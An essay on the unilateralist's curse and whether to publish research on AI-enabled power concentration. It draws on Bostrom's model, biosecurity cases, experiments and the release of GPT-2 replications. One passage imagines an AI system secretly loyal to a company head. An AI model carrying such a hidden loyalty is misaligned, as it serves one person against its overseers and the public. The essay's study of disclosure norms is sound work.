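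But warnings have backfired in other fields, and Lewis and colleagues cite two examples. When governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and began developing its own. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Neither warning had to explain how to make a weapon to have this effect. Both came from governments, however, and a government's fear is better evidence that a weapon works than a researcher's blog post would be. The examples also show only that a warning can do harm, and the Geneva protocols may still have prevented more harm than they caused.

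The premise holds if some papers are harmful and authors can't reliably tell which, even if most papers aren't harmful. Suppose that one paper in ten has a value of -1 and the other nine have a value of +1. If a single author judged each paper, about 2% of those published would be harmful. If 20 authors were able to publish each one, nearly 10% would be, almost the same as if nobody had judged them at all.

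### What a colleague's silence shows

An author with a new finding may notice that no colleague has published it. If the colleagues had all considered it and held back, this would be a strong reason to do the same. But most of them may never have had the idea, and others may have been busy or thought it too dull to write up. Even a journal's rejection says little, since editors turn down papers for many reasons. (The two journals that rejected the horsepox paper may have had no safety concerns at all.)

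People who withhold a finding for safety reasons seldom say so, because explaining why would reveal it. Rotblat at first told nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that other physicists did the same. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published it. The next person to make the same discovery can't know that anyone decided against releasing it.

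How much silence tells an author therefore depends on how likely it is that each colleague considered the paper. Suppose the author thinks it equally likely to be worth -1 or +1. In the standard example, a colleague who has considered it stays silent 84% of the time if it is harmful and 16% if it is beneficial, so one deliberate refusal favours "harmful" by 5.3 to 1. If the colleague considered it only with probability q, those chances of silence become 1 - 0.159q and 1 - 0.841q. For the author's 19 colleagues, this gives:

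| Chance q that each colleague considers the paper | Odds in favour of "harmful" if all 19 have been silent | Chance that at least one of the 19 would release a harmful paper |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 to 1 | 14% |
| 25% | 41 to 1 | 54% |
| 100% | over 50 trillion to 1 | 96% |

The absurd figure in the bottom row assumes that errors are independent, and any overlap between them would make it far smaller. The top row is probably more accurate for a new idea. In that case, a single colleague who says "I thought about this and decided not to publish" gives the author more evidence than the silence of all 19.

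### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

An author who believes a paper is harmful might publish it anyway, reasoning that someone else soon will and that holding back would achieve nothing. This reasoning looks sound in the standard example, where one author's restraint rarely changes the outcome because there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other 19 publishes.

One problem is that the other 19 can reason the same way. If they all act on the prediction, they will make it come true, and the paper will come out even if every one of them believes it is harmful.

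The argument also conflicts with the usual excuse for ignoring colleagues' silence, which is that they probably haven't considered the paper. If they probably have, their silence is a warning, and if they probably haven't, they are less likely to publish it. The table shows the strength of the warning and the likelihood of publication rising together. The exception is a subject that is suddenly becoming popular, where few people may have considered an idea so far but many may be about to. Some findings will fit this exception, since more people are able to write about AI and power each year, but an author should have evidence of it, such as a colleague's announced plans.

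Even a correct prediction that someone else will publish the same analysis does not settle whether to publish it now. If the same text will appear next month regardless, publishing now adds only a month of harm and a month of benefit. The decision then matters less, but publishing could still be wrong. If the other release is two years away, waiting might give an institution time to close a gap, or it might leave the public without a warning when it most needs one. The later version may also be less detailed or attract less attention.

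The argument is stronger when the author's version would be safer than the one it pre-empts, or would prevent an accident. In 2001 Australian researchers published their finding that an altered mouse virus could kill vaccinated mice. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government judged publication safer largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. A power-concentration analysis could likewise warn an agency that is about to give one official unchecked control of an AI system without seeing the risk.

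A related argument is that the people who might misuse a finding already know it. Lewis and colleagues think this depends on who those people are. A few sophisticated actors will probably rediscover anything easy, so sharing it with them does little harm, but many unsophisticated actors might never discover it alone. The leaders whom Forethought worries about can mostly hire experts, which favours openness, although Hadshar's example of a less informed head of state is an exception. Authors are also poor judges of what is obvious. Thiel saw nothing new in the steps of the horsepox work, yet Inglesby quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the World Health Organization's smallpox research committee, who said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do.

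The *Progressive* case does not clearly support the argument. Other newspapers did publish the secret within months, but by then a court case had made it famous. Nobody knows whether they would have published it if the magazine had quietly dropped the article.

### Three imagined papers

Almost anyone in the field could write a survey of the risk factors for power concentration, so such a survey easily meets the model's premise about several authors, but it meets few of the other premises. Earlier surveys have already made most of its contents public, so a new one mainly changes how much attention the subject gets. That depends heavily on who wrote it and whom it presents as the threat, and authors' politics may affect whom they present as the threat as much as their estimates do. The survey is probably worth publishing, in which case the curse does no harm. If surveys do cause harm, they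 will do it gradually, by convincing powerful people that their rivals are preparing to seize power, and no single author's decision to publish will have caused it.

A paper that gives detailed steps fits the model much better. Someone who wants to follow the steps won't care who wrote them, and nobody can take them back once they are published. Well-meaning authors all want the plan to fail, so they will disagree mostly about facts, especially how much a hostile reader already knows. Fewer people could write such a paper, but everyone who reads the draft could pass it on. If publishing it would be obviously harmful, the curse is still weak, because hardly anyone would misjudge it. The danger is greater when the steps look familiar to specialists and one author concludes that they are familiar to everyone. The horsepox experts disagreed about whether what specialists knew was also familiar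 to others.

The hardest paper to judge is one that proposes a safeguard and thereby reveals a gap in existing ones. The value of publishing it may be close to zero and may change sign, because the paper is dangerous only until somebody closes the gap. Authors therefore have to guess how fast an institution will act, which its own staff may know more about, and honest guesses could differ widely. If 20 authors are able to publish, that variation is enough for one of them to do so too early.

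The model assumes that every author estimates the harm of publishing, however badly, so it leaves out authors who never consider the harm. Someone absorbed in designing a safeguard, for example, may not notice that the design reveals a weakness. The advice from 80,000 Hours to prefer safeguards to detailed threat modelling is sensible in general, but an author who follows it could publish such a weakness without considering whether they should.

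## The principle of conformity and the opposite error of withholding too much

An author who sees that their proposed safeguard reveals a gap should remember that others may face the same choice about whether to publish. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity for such unilateralist situations. Under this principle, people acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone followed it. In spoiler cases, where one person can block an action, they should likewise become less ready to block it alone.

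The principle of conformity sets a goal but does not specify how to reach it. An author who overcorrects, or who applies the principle where the curse does not arise, makes the opposite error of withholding work that would have done good.

### Ways of following the principle

Bostrom and colleagues describe three models. In the first, collective deliberation, authors share their evidence and reasoning to try to reach agreement. When they agree, this works very well because the group can act on its pooled estimate. But authors may not know of each other, discussion takes time, and people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence. In publishing, an author who wants to discuss whether to release a finding also usually has to reveal it to the others first.

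In the meta-rationality model, each author adjusts their own estimate because equally competent people may have reached different ones. The idea draws on Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and their current probabilities are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on). Real authors start from different beliefs and rarely know one another's honest estimates, but they can still adjust by raising their threshold for publishing, which they can do without talking to anyone.

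In the moral deference model, authors keep their opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their simplest illustration is that the tallest person able to act decides and everyone else stays out of it. In the standard example, this would cut the chance of release from 97% to 16%, because only one person's error would count. But nobody would accept such a rule, and it offers no protection against the tallest person's mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest three more plausible norms, which a group could combine:

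1. Defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
2. Promote a majority vote among those able to act, and follow the result.
3. If there is no vote, act only if you think a majority would have been in favour.

They illustrate the first norm with a group of scientific journals that agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information open to misuse. This norm works less well across borders, because the most permissive country decides when laws differ and no treaty covers the matter. People can also create a procedure where none exists. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

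The third norm needs no communication, but it requires authors to predict each other's views. The author with the highest estimate has to realise that they are unusually optimistic. Someone who assumes that most colleagues agree with them will publish anyway. Bostrom and colleagues still expect the norm to help somewhat, because some optimists know that they are optimists.

### Deriving the adjusted threshold

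Suppose that the true values of papers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that authors' errors are the same as in the standard example. Each of N authors publishes if their estimate is above a threshold T. A paper with true value V stays unpublished only if every author's error is below T - V, which has probability Φ(T - V)^N. The expected value of using this threshold is therefore

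W(T) = ∫ V φ(V) [1 - Φ(T - V)^N] dV,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all values of V. Raising T slightly makes a difference only when one author's estimate is exactly at the threshold and everyone else's is below it. Setting the derivative of W to zero gives

∫ V φ(V) φ(T - V) Φ(T - V)^(N-1) dV = 0.

Here φ(V) is how common papers of value V are, φ(T - V) is how likely one author is to estimate such a paper's value at T, and the last factor is the probability that the other N - 1 estimates are lower. So at the right threshold, publishing has an expected value of zero given that one's own estimate is T and all the others are lower. An author should publish if their estimate is above T and withhold the paper if it is below.

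A single author should publish whenever their estimate is above zero. For two authors, the condition simplifies to

T = √(2/3) × φ(T/√6) / Φ(T/√6),

which gives T = 0.54. Bostrom and colleagues report this value, and a threshold of 1 for four authors. Solving the same equation for 20 authors gives 1.84. The table shows how the threshold changes the outcome for a harmful paper worth -1 and a beneficial one worth +1.

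| Authors | Threshold T | Harmful paper released if authors publish above zero | Harmful paper released if they publish above T | Beneficial paper withheld if they publish above T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 97% | 4% | 1% |

If everyone uses the right threshold, both kinds of error become rarer as the group grows. Each author is far more cautious, but more authors have a chance to recognize a good paper's value. The main drawback is that mildly beneficial papers are withheld more often. With 20 authors, a paper worth +0.5 stays unpublished 15% of the time, whereas authors who published whenever they estimated its value to be above zero would almost never withhold it.

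### What an author would need to know

To calculate the threshold T, an author needs to know how many others could publish, how large their errors are, how much those errors overlap, what papers of this kind are usually worth and what rule the others follow. The last of these matters a great deal. With two authors, the threshold is 0.54 if the colleague uses the same threshold, but 0.84 if the colleague publishes whenever their estimate is above zero, because that colleague's silence would be stronger evidence against publishing. If the colleague would never publish, their silence provides no evidence and the threshold falls to zero.

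The number of people who have thought of the paper matters even more. If each of the 20 authors has a 5% chance of having the idea, the threshold drops from 1.84 to about 0.3. Overlapping errors also lower it, because silence from colleagues who share an author's mistakes provides less information. The average value of papers has only a modest effect in a large group. If it were +1 instead of 0, the threshold for 20 authors would fall to about 1.6.

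Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number. The model's precise thresholds are therefore of little use to someone deciding whether to publish a real paper. But the model still implies that an author should want a clear margin of benefit before publishing, and a wider one if many people have probably considered the same paper and held back. A small margin is enough for a new idea that few others have had.

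### When withholding hides the answer

In October 2013 two papers described an apparently new form of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health had found it while investigating a case of infant botulism. They called it type H and reported that no available antitoxin worked against it. According to WKNO FM's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2013), the researchers did not want to disclose the toxin's genetic sequence, and the editors of *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to withhold it until new treatments existed.

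Several experts approved of the decision to withhold the sequence. David Relman, a microbiologist whom the editors had consulted, told the US radio network NPR that the authors had acted responsibly. In a 2013 editorial, *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, including Relman, praised the decision but asked who would have access to the sequence, how other scientists would confirm the findings, and when the secrecy would end.

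It is unclear how much outside scrutiny the decision received. According to the journal's editorial, as reported in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the researchers had consulted several government agencies and received approval to publish without the sequence. But Korch (2014), writing for the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, said that officials had talked to one of the researchers but had not seen the manuscripts, approved publication, or recommended withholding anything. Relman, who sat on the government's biosecurity advisory board, said that none of its members had heard of the work until the editors sent it to him.

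The California laboratory also kept the bacteria to itself, so nobody else could check whether the toxin was as dangerous as it seemed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for a sample, according to Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Its scientists then found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that the antitoxin in the national stockpile neutralised it. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, that the California team might have used a weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

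The researchers had withheld the sequence because they thought no treatment existed, and this made it harder to discover that one did. Lewis and colleagues note that the decision limited how many groups could work on countermeasures, and conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the advisory board, still thought it was right to keep the sequence out of the published papers. But he argued that the laboratory should have shared the bacteria sooner and could have given the sequence to qualified researchers in confidence. The department replied that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

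The delay did no known harm, and the caution would have looked wise if the antitoxin had really failed. So the case is better evidence that secrecy can prolong a mistake than that it causes deaths. A researcher studying power concentration could make the same kind of mistake by thinking they have found a gap in a company's controls when another control closes it. If they tell nobody, they may keep believing in the gap for years, and if it is real, nobody will fix it. Unlike the California laboratory, however, they may have good reason not to consult the people best able to check, because those people could be the ones their analysis warns about.

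### The record of useful dissent

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history is awkward for their principle, because much of what people now consider progress began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved. In their 2013 working paper, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. They add that his case may not fit the model, since it is unclear how many others could have done what he did or whether everyone involved was acting for the common good.

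One of their replies is that people may remember successful dissenters better than failed ones. Another is that humanity may have been lucky, since many separate decisions to pursue science and invention could amount to a single large bet that turned out well even if it was unwise on the evidence at the time. Neither reply gives an author today much reason to reject the principle.

Their remaining reply is that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If those reasons still apply, cancelling the curse alone could make things worse. Suppose the 20 authors in the standard example are timid and underestimate the value of every paper by one standard deviation. If they publish whenever their estimate is above zero, they release the harmful paper 37% of the time and almost never withhold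 one worth +1. If they raise the threshold to 1.84 to cancel the curse, they release the harmful paper about 0.1% of the time but withhold the beneficial one 51% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists are no longer so timid, because science now rewards originality. Power-concentration researchers may be an exception, since some of them depend on the companies and governments they write about for jobs, grants or access. But these researchers also have reasons to publish, such as credit and influence. Nobody has measured whether the pressure to publish or the pressure to withhold is stronger, so an author who already feels nervous about publishing should be careful not to count the same worry twice.

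Hornbein (2020) takes the historical argument further in a forum essay, *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, contending that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs in most areas. He argues that people already hold back out of conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment, and that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. His examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. He accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but thinks that the dangers there are well known and that well-meaning people contribute little to them. He believes that anyone who wants an author to stay silent should point to a specific harm.

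His examples are poor evidence against the principle. He chose people whose actions turned out well, and Tubman and Schindler were opposing people who did not share their aims, while the model only covers groups whose members want the same thing. Asking critics to name specific harms is reasonable, but one who does so in public may spread the information they want to contain. The horsepox dispute shows that experts can disagree about a danger.

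In the comments on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, one reader offered Machiavelli's *The Prince* as a historical example of something one person could do alone with great influence. Another, discussing the printing press, replied that a text achieves nothing unless many readers accept it. This is mostly true of a warning, which has to persuade voters or legislators, but much less true of a method for seizing power, which needs only one capable reader.

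A mathematical model in *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) also supports dissent. In it, N people search for a target in one of many boxes, and each has a clue that is right with probability p. If they all follow their own clues, someone finds the target with probability 1 - (1 - p)^N, the same formula as for the curse. If they agree to open only the box that most clues point to, they can't do better, because somebody would have opened that box anyway. Partial conformity only reduces their chances.

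With 20 searchers and a p of 15.9%, the chance of success is 97%, the same as the chance that someone releases a harmful paper in the standard example. The two cases lead to opposite conclusions because opening an empty box does no damage, so a group should try many boxes, whereas a single harmful release affects everyone. Doing research is more like opening boxes, and publishing a dangerous result is more like the curse. Researchers therefore have good reason to explore unpopular ideas but still consider their colleagues' views before publishing, and one reader's comment on Hornbein's essay recommends much the same.

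### Where institutions already absorb the curse

Armstrong accepts the argument for the principle but thinks society often manages without it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should pass it on to the next stage of development, even if the program also flags possible side effects, because later tests are designed to detect them. Markets similarly benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people expect to fail. When countries negotiate over a shared problem, they have to exchange information before any of them acts.

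Armstrong makes exceptions for tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), under-regulated areas and new technologies. Society has little experience of extreme disasters, so people have to rely on theoretical models and their estimates vary more, which makes the curse worse. His example of an under-regulated product is leaded petrol, which governments in the 1920s were unable to control. New technologies rarely arrive with good rules in place. He puts future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

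His reasons were about inventions and experiments, but they also apply to papers that reveal a method for seizing power. The harm would be rare and extreme, and nothing like a drug trial tests a forum post before people read it. An institution could still fix the weakness a paper revealed before anyone used it, though authors can't count on that. General surveys of the risk are different, because critics can correct most of their mistakes after publication.

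### Daniel Ellsberg and the choice of voters

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of the others with access to the documents thought a leak would do more harm than good. If so, and if Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among everyone able to leak them, he would have kept quiet, which many people would consider the wrong result.

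Their answer is that the vote could include more people. Those who had most to gain from the leak, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, could not have carried it out. Arguably, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, or everyone competent to judge it. But outsiders don't know what a secret document contains, and telling them would amount to publishing it. The 2013 paper suggests imagining that they do know, and asking whether they would vote to release the document in the real world, where few people know its contents.

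There are also reasons to deny a vote to some of those who are able to act. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each carry out a project to cool the climate. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others without accepting the same limits, and excluding it might encourage countries to cooperate.

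A reader who commented on Hornbein's essay gave a simpler explanation of why the principle goes wrong here. Most of the officials who chose not to leak the papers had been involved in the actions the papers revealed, so they can't be treated as neutral judges of the common good. On this view, the principle didn't apply to Ellsberg's situation.

For power-concentration analyses, the choice of voters can reverse the result. An employee might learn that a few executives plan to keep the company's most capable AI system to themselves. Colleagues might vote for silence, out of loyalty or because they own shares, while an informed public would probably want to know. But the public might well vote against publishing instructions for a coup, since nearly everyone would lose if one succeeded. A wider vote therefore favours disclosing some things and keeping others secret, which seems right. However,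 the author has to imagine how people would vote, and an optimistic author will tend to assume that they share this optimism.

### When conformity helps the powerful

The 2013 working paper had a separate section on a broader danger, that the principle could help already powerful groups coordinate. Its example was a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could destroy by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss leaves as soon as he sees fit, without considering the others' views. A footnote adds that the bosses might sincerely believe they were serving the common good, and so might try to follow the principle and keep the cartel together. The 2016 article dropped this section and moved Ellsberg's case to the discussion of history.

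This is the most important objection to the principle for research intended to check power. Until AI can replace the people a would-be dictator depends on, those people can stop something by withdrawing, as the mafia bosses could. Suppose an engineer suspects that an AI system has a hidden loyalty to the head of the company, but every colleague considers the system harmless. An engineer who followed a norm of going along with the majority would not make trouble, even though this is when one person's refusal to conform could matter most.

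Researchers outside these institutions face a related problem if they follow the first norm and defer to existing institutions, because those with most authority over AI include the governments and companies whose leaders might misuse it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this norm can mean deferring to biased people or procedures. In the 2013 paper they compare their norms to an argument by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is normally justified if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by judging for themselves. By that standard, a researcher has little reason to let officials decide whether the public may read an analysis of how those officials could seize power.

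Powerful people could also exploit the principle without any formal authority. If authors hesitate whenever enough of their colleagues object, anyone who wants an analysis suppressed can encourage objections on safety grounds. A company could influence the majority view by hiring or funding many of the people able to write about the subject. The objectors could all be sincere, since the company would only have to choose people who already preferred not to publish.

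Part of the answer is that the principle applies only to people acting for the common good, so an author can give less weight to objections from people who would benefit from silence. But an author who is eager to publish can find a selfish motive behind almost any objection. It is safer to check whether people with no stake in the matter raise the same objection.

A second answer is that conformity doesn't always favour the powerful. If a few dozen researchers agree not to publish a step-by-step method for a coup, they keep it from people who want power, whereas withholding a warning that one official is about to gain unchecked control of an AI system helps that official. The objection is therefore strong for warnings but weak for methods. Many analyses contain both, and authors may misjudge how much of a method they need to reveal to make the warning convincing.

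Waiting to publish a warning can also be irreversible, because if someone permanently seizes power in the meantime, nobody will be left who could act on it. This weakens the argument that waiting is safer because only publication is irreversible. When a seizure of power seems close and a warning gives little help to anyone planning it, an author should therefore require a much smaller margin of benefit to publish than the threshold for a large group would suggest.

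## What an author can do alone and by consulting colleagues

The simplest way to allow for the curse is to require a wider margin of benefit before publishing. An author can do this without telling anyone, but only if they recognize that others could publish the same finding and judge how much weight to give the fact that those people haven't. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this. Asking colleagues for their views is easier than inferring them, but it reveals the finding to more people.

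### Do people correct for the curse unaided?

The most direct evidence is *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. (This is Joshua Lewis of New York University, not the Lewis who wrote about horsepox.) It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplemental studies with 847. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with members of the public. As in Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone who could bring about an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

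Participants often acted when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being the only person responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back when acting looked worthwhile. On balance, they usually acted too often, but the fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

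*Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation, reconstructs one of the games. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability. Each player privately gets a clue that names a box and the percentage chance, from 51 to 100, that the clue is right. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Players decide in advance how strong a clue for B must be for them to insist on B.

The best threshold is easy to derive if clue strengths are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Suppose that n players all use the threshold t, written as a fraction. A given player stays quiet with probability t² if the prize is in B, and with probability t(2 - t) if it is in A. A player whose clue is exactly at the threshold changes the outcome only if the other n - 1 players stay quiet, so at the best threshold the clue and those silences cancel out:

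t/(1 - t) = ((2 - t)/t)^(n-1).

This gives a threshold of 74% for three players and 96% for 40. In Baldava's fit to the experimental data, when the prize was one cent, the average player demanded a 76% clue in a group of three and a 77% clue in a group of 40. So people in small groups used about the right threshold, but they hardly adjusted it for the size of the group. If all 40 players used 77%, they would wrongly open B in 89% of the rounds in which the prize was in A, compared with 6% if they used 96%.

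Raising the prize to a dollar made players about four points more cautious, although the best threshold doesn't depend on the prize. The resulting level of caution is slightly too high for a group of three and far too low for a group of 40, which would still wrongly open B 77% of the time. Baldava's figures are smoothed, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern, which agrees with what Joshua Lewis and his co-authors report.

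The scenario studies included people similar to those who might write a power-concentration analysis, but an imagined case is probably easier to judge well than a real one. Participants are told that several people can act, whereas an author with a new finding may never think about other authors. Participants also earn no credit for being the one who acts, while a paper can build its author's reputation. Authors should also fear blame less when nobody could trace a seizure of power back to a forum post. However, an author may decide more carefully than a participant, after spending months on a paper and hearing objections along the way. The studies are good evidence that well-meaning professionals act too often, but they don't show how often researchers in this field would.

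### Why it is easier to ask than to infer

Caviola, one of the four co-authors, lists the working paper under a later title, which attributes unilateral decisions to "failures of reasoning". Work on voting suggests that people often fail to consider what others must know if their own choice is decisive. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, ran elections in which all the voters wanted the same result and a vote mattered only when it was decisive. Depending on the feedback they received, between 50% and 80% of participants failed to vote in the best way.

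In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, an earlier version of the study, Esponda and Vespa (2012) report that practice didn't correct the mistake, and neither did hints that a vote counts only when it is decisive. People mainly had trouble drawing conclusions from hypothetical events, and did better with events that had happened.

Other experiments are more encouraging and suggest that people can reason this way, though not reliably. In Ward's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Experimental Economics*, many participants voted as if they understood the point in several versions of a jury game, but they largely failed in another. Ward suggests that the strategies in that version may have been too counterintuitive to learn much from.

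An author deciding alone has to imagine that everyone else who had the idea kept quiet, and ask what they knew. Few authors could answer that well, and the voting experiments suggest that telling them about the curse would help less than one might hope. If a colleague says "I wouldn't publish this", the author has a real objection to consider instead of an imagined one.

Authors working alone can write down each judgement they make of a paper and act on the average, rather than publish the first time it looks good. In the standard example, an author who judges the harmful paper four times, with independent errors, and publishes it the first time it looks good has a 50% chance of publishing it. Acting on the average of the four judgements reduces that chance to 2.3%, though errors that persist from one judgement to the next would make the real gain smaller.

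### How to consult

Pre-publication consultation means asking chosen colleagues whether and in what form to publish. The field has no publicly known test of a procedure for this, so the advice here is based on the model and on cases in other fields.

An author can ask colleagues before starting the research or after writing a draft. At the start they have only a question to discuss, so a leak reveals little, and the author has not yet spent months on work they would hate to waste. But colleagues can't judge details that don't exist yet, so it makes sense to ask about the topic first and the text later, and to ask again if the research turns up something worse than expected. The World Health Organization's smallpox committee heard about the horsepox virus only after the team had made it, when advice could affect publication but not the work itself.

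The best people to ask are those whose mistakes probably differ from the author's. A close colleague with the same funder is less useful than a stranger who has worked in the kind of institution the paper describes. The author should choose reviewers before learning what they think of the piece, and include someone who tends to be cautious. Current staff at a company or ministry may know best whether a weakness is real, but they may answer to the person the paper warns about. A former employee might know nearly as much and have less reason to oppose publication.

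Not every reviewer needs to see the draft. An author can begin by describing the type of finding, such as "a gap in how an agency approves software, with enough detail to exploit it". Some reviewers can advise on publication from that alone. Others will need an outline, and perhaps one or two will need the sensitive passage. Before seeing the finding, each should agree to keep it secret and not to release it themselves if the author decides against publishing.

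The author then has to ask explicitly about publication, because a reviewer who receives a draft will usually check whether the argument is correct. The author can ask whether the piece should come out at all, whether a version without certain passages would keep most of the benefit, and whether the reviewer has had the same idea before and deliberately kept it back. Reviewers should answer before they hear the author's opinion or one another's, since people tend to drift towards a confident first answer. They should also say how strongly they feel, so that a lukewarm yes doesn't cancel out an emphatic no.

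### What counts as a no

Suppose that each of the 20 authors in the standard example asks four colleagues, and that all the errors are independent. The average of five estimates has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.447. A harmful paper worth -1 now looks beneficial only if the average is more than 2.24 standard deviations too high, so an author who follows the average publishes it 1.3% of the time, compared with 15.9% without advice. But if every author has a separate set of colleagues, the chance that at least one of the 20 publishes is

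1 - (1 - 0.0127)^20 = 22.5%.

That is much lower than 97%, but still more than one in five. Asking only one colleague lowers the chance to 80%, while asking nine lowers it to 1.6%. In a small field, 20 authors could not find 80 different reviewers, so several would ask the same people. This would make their decisions more alike and lower the chance of release. The effect is strongest when all authors consult the same panel.

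Colleagues usually won't give an author numerical estimates to average. Their answers will be closer to votes, and the author needs to decide in advance how many are enough to publish. The next table compares possible rules for an author and four colleagues, for a harmful paper worth -1 and a beneficial paper worth +1.

| Rule for publishing | One author publishes the harmful paper | At least one of 20 authors publishes it | One author withholds the beneficial paper |
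|---|---|---|---|
| The average estimate is above zero | 1.3% | 22.5% | 1.3% |
| At least three of the five are in favour | 3.1% | 47% | 3.1% |
| At least four of the five are in favour | 0.3% | 5% | 18% |
| All five are in favour | 0.01% | 0.2% | 58% |

Requiring all five answers to be favourable gives a very poor result in the last column, but this matters less if many authors have had the same idea. With 20 of them, somebody will almost certainly get five favourable answers for a paper worth +1. If only one author has had the idea, the rule would suppress that paper more than half the time. So authors should be strict about findings that many people could reach, and can accept a simple majority for a finding that probably nobody else has thought of, unless the possible harm is extreme.

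An author who asks colleagues whether to publish should not count silence as approval. If a colleague approves on the condition that section four is removed, and the author keeps it, the author should count that answer as a no. The author should write down whatever rule they will use to decide before reading the replies, because it is easy to find reasons to discount an objection after hearing it.

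### How consultation goes wrong

The 1.3% figure assumes that colleagues' errors are independent, but most people ask their friends, who may share their errors. If half the variance in each person's error is common to an author and their friends, an author who follows the average of the five opinions still publishes the harmful paper 9.8% of the time. If each of the 20 authors had a separate circle of friends like this, the chance would be 87% that at least one published the paper. Each author would also feel more confident after hearing the same mistake from their friends.

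Choosing agreeable reviewers does similar damage. If the four colleagues each overestimate the paper's value by half a standard deviation on average, an author who follows the average publishes the harmful paper 9% of the time. Authors may do this unintentionally, since they naturally turn to people who like their work. Asking one person after another until somebody approves is worse. An author willing to ask up to four people this way has a 50% chance of getting approval for the harmful paper, for the same reason that four authors acting alone have a 50% chance of releasing it.

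Consultation also spreads the finding. If an author is the only person to have had a harmful idea and would publish it 15.9% of the time without advice, consulting four discreet colleagues reduces this to 1.3%. But if each colleague has a 4% chance of releasing the finding or letting it slip, the total chance that it gets out is about 16%, roughly the same as without consultation. If all five people acted on their own opinions, the chance would be 58%. An early conversation about the general topic carries much less of this risk, which is another reason to have one.

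Consulting a few discreet colleagues who don't all think alike still greatly improves an author's judgement. But colleagues can do nothing about an author who never asks them, as the history of one language model illustrates.

### Copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an AI model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company had trained four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). It released only the smallest because it worried that people would misuse the larger ones and wanted to learn from the small one first, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

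Within months Connor Leahy had trained a copy of the largest version of GPT-2 on his own initiative. He planned to release it, but first published his reasons and asked for arguments that might change his mind. Many people responded, and he decided to withhold the model. OpenAI also helped him find out how weak it was. In *Addendum* he reports that it scored 109.47 on one test of text prediction, where lower is better and GPT-2 scored 8.63. He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message.

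Leahy is a good example of an author who asked, listened and changed course. His public appeal also reached people he would never have chosen to consult. However, he asked after he had trained the model, and he withheld only part of the work. His technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, linked to his code and to instructions for building the training data. Someone writing a power-concentration analysis could not copy his method exactly, because he could discuss his model publicly without releasing it, while public debate about a written finding tends to reveal the finding.

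Later that year, after OpenAI had released its second-largest version, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice and released their own copy of the model. They had no previous experience with language models, and the computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues say they thought the release was reasonable because their replication was "not unique" and large models were the best available means of countering machine-written text.

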